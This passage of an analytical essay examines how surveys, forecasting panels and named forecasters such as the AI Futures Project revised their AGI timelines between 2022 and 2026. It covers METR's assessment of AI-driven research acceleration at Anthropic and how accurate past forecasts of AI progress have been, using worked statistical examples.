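Wording seems to multiply the forecast distance to a milestone rather than add a fixed number of years. Between 2022 and 2023, HLMI went from 38 to 24 years away, a fall of 37%, and full automation of labour went from 142 to 93 years away, a fall of 35%. The forecast dates moved earlier by very different amounts, 13 and 48 years, but the distances shrank by almost the same proportion. In the next survey they fell again, by 25% and 20%. Even the question format that gave the later HLMI date in 2023 put it 34 years away, closer than the combined 2022 figure. This is the best evidence in the surveys that researchers' average opinion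 changed.

A change of one to three years between two of these surveys could easily come from the survey itself, without any news. If 60% of the usable answers came from the fixed-probability format instead of 50%, the combined median would move about 1.7 years earlier. The formats start with equal shares, but the analysts removed answers in which the probability fell as time passed, and one format may produce more of those. If the share of respondents educated in Asia rose by 20 points, the date would move about two years. The five-year change from 2023 to 2024 is harder to dismiss because it appears in both questions, but part of it could have the same causes.

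Comparing surveys by different organisations is even riskier, because the effects of their wording don't cancel out. Sarma and colleagues conclude that forecasts have moved earlier across definitions, but that the dates themselves depend heavily on the definition used.

### The same trouble with doom

The surveys also ask for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. According to Portfolio.hu, the median answer to the general version of this question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024.

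Wording alone had already produced a difference that large. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about extinction-level outcomes in four ways, and the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%. The median for the wording that produced 51% was therefore at least 10%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small group in the middle changes its answer.

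People with less training in the subject may be even easier to sway. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw example odds of rare events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who didn't.

### Asking the same people again

Two separate samples can show that average opinion has changed, but not that anyone changed their mind. Many people who published in 2022 had not published in 2021, and newcomers who forecast earlier dates could move the average even if everyone else's forecasts stayed the same.

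Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, tried to avoid this problem by writing in 2019 to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. Of the 84 who replied, the team could match 49 to their earlier answers to the same question in the same format. This group's median for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the 14-year change was not statistically significant.

The team also surveyed a fresh sample of researchers, whose median forecast was 2060. The 2016 sample's median was 2058 when the team averaged its answers the same way. (AI Impacts' own method gives 2061 for those 2016 answers.) The two medians are close, but they are for different milestones. The fresh sample dated machines that beat the typical worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, which is easier than the 2016 milestone of beating everyone at every task. An easier milestone should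 come sooner, so either forecasts had moved later or the respondents paid little attention to the definition.

Their dates for narrower milestones did change. In 2016, researchers expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 they expected it by 2034, 25 years sooner. Their date for human-level AI did not change over that period. Between 2022 and 2023, their date for HLMI changed sharply while their dates for particular tasks barely changed. Researchers' dates for human-level AI seem only loosely connected to their expectations about particular tasks.

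A panel, which asks the same people again, is better evidence about updating because it compares each person with themselves. Some people say 2035 and others say 2150, and in two separate samples those differences hide any change. Suppose individual dates have a standard deviation of σ and a person's two answers have a correlation of ρ. With *n* people each time, the standard error of the average change is

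σ√(2/*n*) for separate samples, and σ√(2(1 − ρ)/*n*) for a panel.

This example uses invented but plausible values of 65 years for the standard deviation of individual forecasts (σ) and 0.7 for the correlation between the same person's answers in two surveys (ρ). The change in the mean forecast then has a standard error of 13 years if the surveys use separate samples of 49 people, and about seven years if they ask the same 49 people both times. A change has to be roughly twice the standard error to stand out from chance, which means about 26 years for separate samples and 14 for the same group.

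A panel of 49 could easily miss a real change of ten years in either direction. Zhang and colleagues' result is compatible with no change or with a large move towards later dates. About three of the 14 years require no change of view, because the surveys were about three years apart. On the same invented values, a panel would need about 800 people to detect a five-year change four times out of five. Even if all 352 original respondents had replied, the survey would have missed a five-year change about half the time.

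The 49 may also differ from the people who didn't reply. Only 14% of those who answered again had a first degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't, and people educated there tend to give earlier dates. This would bias the panel's change only if people educated in Asia also update differently, and nobody knows whether they do. A larger limitation is that both rounds took place before ChatGPT, so the panel can't show whether the people who said 2060 in 2022 were the ones who said 2047 a year later.

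### The Forecasting Research Institute's dates

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams, with incentives for accuracy and persuasive arguments. The median date for "advanced AI" was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Institute. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. In spring 2026 the Institute asked its expert panel about AGI.

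| | 2022 tournament | Spring 2026 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | One system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answers questions in many fields, solves interview-level programming problems and learns *Montezuma's Revenge* | AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
| Condition | None | Most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
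| Superforecasters | 2060 | 2047 |
| Experts | 2046 | 2050 |

In the last two rows, the superforecasters' median date moves 13 years earlier and the experts' moves four years later. These shifts aren't reliable evidence that either group changed its mind, because the definitions don't match and the two sets of medians don't follow the same people. Only 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts dated advanced AI in the tournament, so a few unusual participants could have shifted either median by years.

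The 2026 milestone is much harder, since a system could pass all four tests and still be a poor lawyer. Superforecasters still gave it an earlier date, which suggests that their views moved by more than 13 years, unless the two groups differed a great deal to begin with. The condition on the 2026 date accounts for some of the gap. The harder definition could explain the experts' whole four-year delay, and they too may well have become more optimistic about AI's progress.

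The tournament also shows how much the description of AGI matters. Superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 75% chance that he would by 2100. Linear interpolation gives about 42% by 2070. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, when it was defined as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transformed the world as profoundly. They gave a 3.8% chance of a year of economic growth above 15% by 2070, one common definition of transformative AI. The later survey also differed in that it offered no reward for accuracy and had more respondents. But it ran from November 2022 to February 2023, just as ChatGPT was making many people expect AGI sooner, so news is unlikely to explain the lower numbers.

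Reports of a survey can also misstate its question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of its panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average expert's answer was 23%. The Institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress and later had to correct it, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question also depends on what panelists will say, so experts who expect their colleagues to be slow to admit that AGI exists should give a later date than they would for AGI itself.

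The Institute does have evidence of how the same people's views changed over time, though on AI's importance rather than an AGI date. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked its panel to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 of the millennium, such as agriculture. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

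These panelists did change their minds on average, and wording can't explain it because the question stayed the same. About three-quarters ended within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. The small rise in the average hides these larger individual changes in both directions. Their answers also don't show how far their AGI dates moved, since someone can expect AI to matter more by 2040 without expecting AGI any sooner. The Institute could find out by asking the same panelists its spring 2026 AGI question again, unchanged.

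## How did named forecasters revise their dates between 2025 and late 2026?

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project pushed their AGI dates later by about three years during 2025, then moved them earlier three times in 2026. They publish their reasons, so we can separate the revisions prompted by news from those prompted by a new forecasting model or by reconsidering their judgments. Much of the 2025 change came from rebuilding their forecasting model, while the 2026 changes came mostly from new measurements.

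### The AI Futures Project's record

In January 2026, Lifland collected both men's past forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. AGI here means TED-AI, the top-expert standard. The April 2026 row is approximate because the project said only that its medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
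|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Apr 2025, with AI 2027 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Jul–Aug 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| Nov 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| Jan 2026 | Dec 2030 | Jan 2035 |
| Apr 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland had both made much larger changes before. Judging from a forecast he made on Metaculus, Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018. By the end of 2022 it was 2027. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, when he discounted early dates because he thought people who expect AGI soon are more likely to go into AI safety. He moved to 2035 in mid-2024, and recalled that this was at least partly because he had been spending time around people with earlier dates.

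The reasons for the 2025 revisions were mixed. In February, Kokotajlo moved his date from 2027 to 2028 because Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic convinced him that AI could do well on benchmarks and still be some way from doing the real work. He suspected he was convinced because progress from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, had slowed. In July, Lifland added two years to his forecast after the group corrected errors in its model and new evidence emerged that AI tools could slow programmers down. By November, Kokotajlo thought events were running somewhat behind the AI 2027 scenario.

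In December 2025 the group released a new model, which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that better modelling changed the group's views more than new evidence did. The main improvement was in how the model handled the automation of AI research. The new model assumed that AI would speed up research less than the old one had assumed, before AI could do all of the coding.

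Both forecasters combined the model's output with their own judgment. Kokotajlo still felt that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away, but he decided that this intuition was probably wrong and went mostly with the model. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the same milestone. He moved it to mid-2032 to allow for a possible shortage of training data and for mistakes he didn't know about. He gave a 10% chance that the milestone would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

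In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reversed direction and moved its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both moved slightly earlier again in August. In November, everyone in the group forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which makes all human researchers at an AI company redundant, would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

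### What the newspapers compared

Press coverage in January 2026 made the change during 2025 look much larger than it was. The Guardian, the Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror reported 2027 from the original scenario alongside a date from the new model. But 2027 was the year the authors had considered most likely (the mode), and the new date was closer to a median, which can be years later than the mode in the same forecast.

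The new date on the project's website came from a single run of the model with every input set to its middle value, so it wasn't quite a median either. To get a median, the modellers run the model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs and find the date by which half of the runs have reached the milestone, which can give a noticeably different answer. The website stated that the inputs were Lifland's, but the newspapers presented the result as the view of Kokotajlo, whose dates were earlier.

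Kokotajlo's median forecast moved about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's moved about three and a half years later. So the Guardian story that Antena 3 relayed combined a real delay in the forecasts with a change in which statistic was reported.

The AI Futures Project acknowledged that the comparison was easy to get wrong because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new modal years. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of AI 2027. It also wrote to the newspapers, but only one replied, and that newspaper denied that its article contained a mistake.

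### Why April's small changes moved the date by years

The April revision shows how sensitive these dates are to their inputs. Kokotajlo changed two numbers:

- He cut the time in which METR's time horizon doubles from 5.5 months to four.
- He cut the horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years of human work to one.

If the best model has an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 4,000-fold to reach three work-years (6,000 hours). That takes about 12.0 doublings. Reaching one work-year takes about 10.4.

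| Inputs | Doublings | Months per doubling | Months to the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both old | 12.0 | 5.5 | 66 |
| Faster doubling only | 12.0 | 4 | 48 |
| Lower threshold only | 10.4 | 5.5 | 57 |
| Both new | 10.4 | 4 | 42 |

Together the changes bring the milestone 24 months closer. The faster doubling accounts for 16 to 18 of those months and the lower threshold for six to nine, depending on which change we make first. The doubling time matters more because it applies to every remaining doubling. With ten to 12 doublings to go, a one-month error in the doubling time moves the date by ten to 12 months, while even a threefold error in the threshold adds or removes only 1.6 doublings.

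Roughly two-thirds of the shift comes from measurement, although that includes some judgement too. METR had released a new version of its test, on which the trend was faster, and the group also reanalysed the older data points. Both changes are news about how well people had been measuring AI progress. The only news about progress itself was that new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024.

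The remaining third came from Kokotajlo lowering the threshold for the milestone because Opus 4.6 impressed him. The model therefore affected his date twice, since it was also a data point on the trend. This is legitimate if Opus 4.6 was more useful in practice than its measured time horizon suggested, but if he was impressed by the same abilities that METR had measured, he counted them twice.

The April update lists only a shorter doubling time of 4.5 months for Lifland, with no new threshold, yet his median still moved by more than a year and a half. The change in direction therefore didn't depend on Kokotajlo's second judgement.

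Besides multiplying doublings by months, the full model allows for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which makes the date later. It also allows for AI speeding up AI research and for the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, both of which make the date earlier. It runs many simulations with different inputs. On balance, these additions make the date earlier. Multiplication alone gives 42 months from April 2026, or autumn 2029, which is over a year later than Kokotajlo's actual median.

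In August the group reduced its reliance on time horizons, partly because nobody knows which horizon amounts to an Automated Coder. It now preferred a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2x, thought that the excess over 1x doubled every five months, and expected an Automated Coder to correspond to 20x. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. Requiring 32x instead would delay the date by less than four months, so an error in the threshold matters less than it did with time horizons. The date still depends heavily on the doubling time. Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months after the group corrected for an unusually strong model, which would bring the date forward to late 2027.

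The August update also settled what the forecasts assume. The group's documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but the authors hadn't thought much about this, and some had explicitly made no such allowance. From then on, all of them forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. If any of them had been allowing for delay, dropping the allowance would have made their date earlier without any news about AI.

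### What METR found at Anthropic

The November revision came five days after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had given METR unusual access to its internal data but kept the right to redact the public version. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

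*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces METR's main conclusions. The doubled pace (range 1.3x to 3x) applies to well-specified tasks in October 2026 and is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

The most concrete public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Three unreleased models strongly affect this result. Without them, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

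METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted.

Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect on their own work. The Indian Express reported that, in informal polls and interviews, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Even if that were accurate, progress wouldn't speed up twelvefold, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. For the same reason, Lifland and colleagues stress that making all progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger achievement than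 making employees 1.7 times as productive.

That 1.7x is their estimate of the speed-up due to AI alone. METR's figures lead to a number close to this if AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 gain in a 1.9x speed-up. A 1.7x speed-up would put the real world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November 2026 was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's.

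### How strong did the evidence have to be?

A forecaster should revise their forecast substantially after seeing something they gave a 4% chance, provided it bears on the question. Calculating how strongly it had to bear on the date of SAR requires two probabilities that the group did not publish in this form. Suppose a forecaster raised the chance of SAR arriving before 2028 from 20%, which fits with Kokotajlo's 50% for before 2029, to 60%, which fits with "likely". The odds would rise sixfold, from 20:80 to 60:40. The forecaster must therefore think METR's finding was six times as likely if SAR arrives before 2028 as if it doesn't.

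Adding the 4% shows what this implies for 1,000 possible futures, as seen from August.

| | Speed-up of 1.7x or more by November 2026 | Smaller speed-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR before 2028 | 24 | 176 | 200 |
| No SAR before 2028 | 16 | 784 | 800 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

A large speed-up appears in 12% of the futures where SAR arrives in time and in 2% of the others. That difference seems believable, because AI that is about to replace every researcher at a company should already be helping them a great deal a year earlier, and such help should be less common in futures where SAR is far off.

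How strong the evidence must be depends on the assumed starting probability. To reach 60%, a forecaster who gave the early date a 30% chance needs evidence 3.5 times as likely under that date as under a later one, and a forecaster who started at 15% needs evidence 8.5 times as likely. Lifland probably needed the stronger evidence because his median was later.

The group's model implied an even larger revision. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7x speed-up in November, the median date for SAR was February 2027, so half of those simulations reached it within about three months. When they also required a 1.2x speed-up in May, the dates were later, because this implied slower growth. The group's own forecasts were more cautious than the filtered model's results.

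Lifland and colleagues had good reason for caution, because the observed pace, to which their model gave only a 4% chance, was also evidence against the model. Suppose they had been 90% sure that the model was sound, and that an alternative would have given that pace a 30% chance. Before the observation, the probability that the model was sound and the pace occurred was 0.9 × 4%, or 3.6%, compared with 0.1 × 30%, or 3%, for the alternative. Their confidence in the model should therefore fall from 90% to about 55%. Filtering the simulations to match the observed pace misses this drop, because every run assumes that the model is right. They looked for what might have gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

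### Was the evidence available earlier?

Mowshowitz changed his own forecast only slightly when METR's report came out. He argued that anyone who made a major change had been mistaken before, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had published an estimate in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that put the speed-up at 1.5x or more.

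He also asked what people had expected METR to find. His question applies the martingale rule, under which anyone who thought METR would probably confirm the companies' claims should have made most of the revision to their forecast before it did.

However, outsiders had reasons to wait. KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so its claims about rapid progress might have been aimed at investors. Its public statements were also mixed. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR also concluded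 that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration, so people who relied on it would have estimated too low.

Outside confirmation can matter more than the original claim, as an invented example shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is speeding up a company's research by at least 1.5x. The company would announce this 90% of the time if it were true and 50% of the time if it weren't, so its announcement should raise the probability to 31%. An independent team with access to the data would confirm the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it weren't, so its confirmation should raise the probability from 31% to 78%. The second update is much larger, but both are sound, because the person had given confirmation only about a 32% chance.

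The timing of publication also exaggerates the jump. The AI Futures Project releases new dates roughly every three or four months, so even if its forecasters had changed their minds gradually in September and October, their published forecasts would show a single move in November. But they called METR's report the biggest influence on their new dates, so Mowshowitz's complaint probably applies to at least part of the revision. They should have recognized from the Opus 5.5 estimate alone that their model had a serious problem.

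### Do some forecasters now overreact?

Mowshowitz also had the opposite worry, that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He gave SAR in 2027 a somewhat less than even chance, and said that without a slowdown he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

His two complaints are compatible. A forecaster can ignore a series of company announcements and then go too far when one striking report arrives.

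A forecaster could overreact by treating METR's estimate as exact. Suppose a forecaster had expected 1.3x, with only a 4% chance of 1.7x or more, and METR then estimated 1.7x with a typical error of about 35% either way, which is roughly what its range suggests. Weighting the two figures by their precision on a logarithmic scale gives about 1.4x. With these invented numbers, a forecaster who trusts their old forecast should conclude that METR's estimate is probably too high. To accept 1.7x, they would have to believe that their old forecast was far too confident or that METR's evidence is much better than its stated range implies.

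The first is quite likely, because the August model now looks wrong. The second is hard for outsiders to judge. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He also acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

### Evidence from OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the forecasters have been extrapolating the wrong numbers. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he used figures that OpenAI and Google published about how AI performs on their own researchers' tasks. At Google, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the corresponding task length was 16 minutes after he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

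Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. They differ from the original AI 2027 scenario's by a factor of more than 100.

Exponential growth closes even a gap of that size quickly. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Part of the gap also comes from a difference in units. METR measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. If that accounts for a factor of ten, the remaining gap is about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google, which would delay the forecasts by seven or eight months.

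Naam's evidence on growth is more damaging, because a longer doubling time delays every later step. If the slow growth he found at OpenAI between June and October 2026 continues, AI will not be able to do months-long tasks in 2027. One weakness of this evidence is that researchers choose which tasks to give the AI. As the models improve, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same length, and the success rate will then understate the improvement.

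Naam and METR may both be right, because they measured different kinds of work. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks whose answers a computer can check, while Naam's figures cover the vague, messy requests that make up much of a researcher's day. SAR has to be able to do both, so a forecaster who uses only METR's estimate needs a reason to think that AI will soon be able to do the messy work too.

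He also questions what caused Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic started behind its rivals, so some of its rapid improvement was catching up. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they left open how much was due to AI. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but companies also spend money on other inputs. If spending explains more of the acceleration than METR thinks, the acceleration should fade when spending growth slows, whereas a speed-up caused by AI should reinforce itself.

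### Who else changed their mind?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's central estimate for the AI-driven part of the speedup is well above that. Greenblatt also influenced the earlier dates. In August 2025, Kokotajlo announced his median of late 2029 the day after talking with Greenblatt, and said he agreed with the direction of Greenblatt's views.

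When Brendan Halstead joined the AI Futures forecasts in August 2026, his model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. He lowered this to 60% because its forecast seemed overconfident. Three months later, like his colleagues, he forecast that SAR, a more advanced milestone, would probably arrive in 2027.

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 model had a median of 2050, now took superintelligence within a year seriously enough to calculate what it would require. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) described that timeline as a naive extrapolation that holds only if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. From the public version, she concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much.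 Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

Paul Christiano, partly in response to the same report, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. These people all revised their forecasts in the same direction at about the same time, but they were not independent. Cotra, for example, thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their comments on her post.

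### Noise or mixed evidence?

Kokotajlo moved his dates later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, then earlier three times. If passing moods had driven these revisions, we would expect the dates to jump back and forth. If each revision were equally likely to continue or reverse the direction of the previous one, a series of seven would contain at most one reversal about 11% of the time. The pattern is therefore weak evidence of underreaction rather than noise. It is even weaker than the 11% figure suggests, because the passage of time would have pushed his median later during 2025 even if he had learned nothing.

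His median moved about three and a half years later between January 2025 and January 2026. Time passing can't explain all of that shift, because a forecaster who assumes a constant chance of arrival would move their median only one year later over the same period.

The evidence was also mixed. A commenter on the group's January 2026 post thought the news of 2025 had made some routes to AGI in 2026 or 2027 more likely and others less likely. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers, had produced an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which favored some routes, but the resulting abilities were uneven, which counted against others. The commenter moved their median date earlier by only about a year. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027, and in November it judged that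 one important part was five months ahead of the scenario.

The largest reversal came from a changed estimate of how much AI helps with research before coding is fully automated. In December 2025 the group lowered this estimate, which was the main reason it pushed its dates back. Eleven months later, METR estimated that AI was already helping more than almost any of the group's simulations had allowed. If METR is right, much of the December revision was a mistake, and the November revision corrected it.

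A sound forecaster can make that mistake, but the small probability that the model gave to being wrong in this direction is harder to defend. Errors in the previous model had made its dates too early, so Lifland had allowed for unknown errors by moving his date for the Automated Coder later. This time the dates appear to have been too late, and a wider range of dates would have allowed for unknown errors better than a later median.

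METR's range allows for another reversal. If the true speed-up is 1.3x and 80% of it is due to AI, the AI-driven part is about 1.24x, which is within the range Greenblatt originally expected.

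## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been so far?

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress since early 2025. They were furthest off on difficult mathematics and programming tests and on AI companies' revenue. People who follow AI closely did better, and the AI 2027 scenario mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. No forecast of when AGI will arrive has resolved, so shorter-term forecasts like these are the main record we can check.

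### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the AI companies' hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his and others' forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months and concluded that he had been too cautious.

In his ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but he thinks only slightly, because what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Eighteen months is three times as long as they expected, so the error is small only compared with errors of decades.

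Many of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. He added figures from AI 2027, his own essay and a survey of AI researchers.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by Sep 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
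| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in Apr 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90bn | $100bn by Jul 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, Dec 2024: about 2054 | Apparently Sep 2026, awaiting validation |
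| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | Most: no | None |

Todd compared central forecasts with outcomes rather than using a scoring rule such as the Brier score. For his own panel forecasts, he also checked whether the outcome fell inside the range he had given. Three of the five did, and in the other two he forecast much slower progress than occurred. If those were 80% ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time, so his personal record proves little.

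He blames two mistakes. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster trend and the old one. Second, he misjudged how low scores grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a test score that has just doubled from 2% to 4% will next double to 8%, not rise to 6%.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and someone looking for overestimates could have chosen others. He also published in October 2026, while most of the panel forecasts in the table were for the end of the year. By October, a forecast for December could already have proved too low, but not yet too high. Todd's own median forecast for revenue from frontier AI, $225bn, may turn out to be an overestimate.

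Scoring forecasts before their deadlines hides overestimates, but it can't explain all the underestimates. Even by the deadline, outcomes should exceed sound median forecasts only half the time, and AI passed Todd's FrontierMath forecast a year early.

The same problem is worse for the mathematics forecast. The researchers who predicted 2054 also predicted dates for many other achievements. We can already see which ones arrived decades early, but we won't know until the 2050s whether any are decades late.

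### People who follow AI closely

One group of forecasters did well on most benchmarks, although Todd's title says almost everyone underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey in which 421 people forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Most had heard about the survey through an AI newsletter or social media, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

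| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 matches a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
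| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Their median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern. Todd forecast FrontierMath months later and looked a year further ahead. That forecast was higher than most of the panel's but eight points lower than this group's. So forecasters could have foreseen the progress in mathematics, at least a year ahead, by following the field.

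This group's revenue forecasts were its least accurate. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that the true level at the end of 2024 was about $6.4bn. Even if the bolder respondents had started from that figure, they might have tripled it to only $19bn, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Institute's own comparison also shows that experts underestimated AI's programming ability. The median expert forecast that AI would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems, and it scored 33%. Todd gives the AI score as 53%, perhaps because the two figures cover different problems or dates. Either score is more than twice the median forecast.

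The panel's time-horizon forecasts are more revealing because they show how fast people expected growth to be. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Institute asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. By May, METR's best measurement had already reached 3.1 hours.

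That measurement exceeded the public's forecast but not the other two, which were for a date more than seven months later. Those two will probably prove too low. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means doubling about every seven months, which was METR's long-run trend. Since 2024 the horizon had been doubling roughly every four months, which would give six hours by December.

The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. The horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, and would reach eight hours in early 2027 even at the slower rate of doubling every seven months. The experts must therefore have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or doubted that anyone could measure such long tasks.

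Todd ranks superforecasters below experts for accuracy, but here the superforecasters predicted faster progress. They may have been catching up with the experts, since their ratings of AI's future importance had also risen more than the experts' had.

### Is the world behind AI 2027 or ahead of it?

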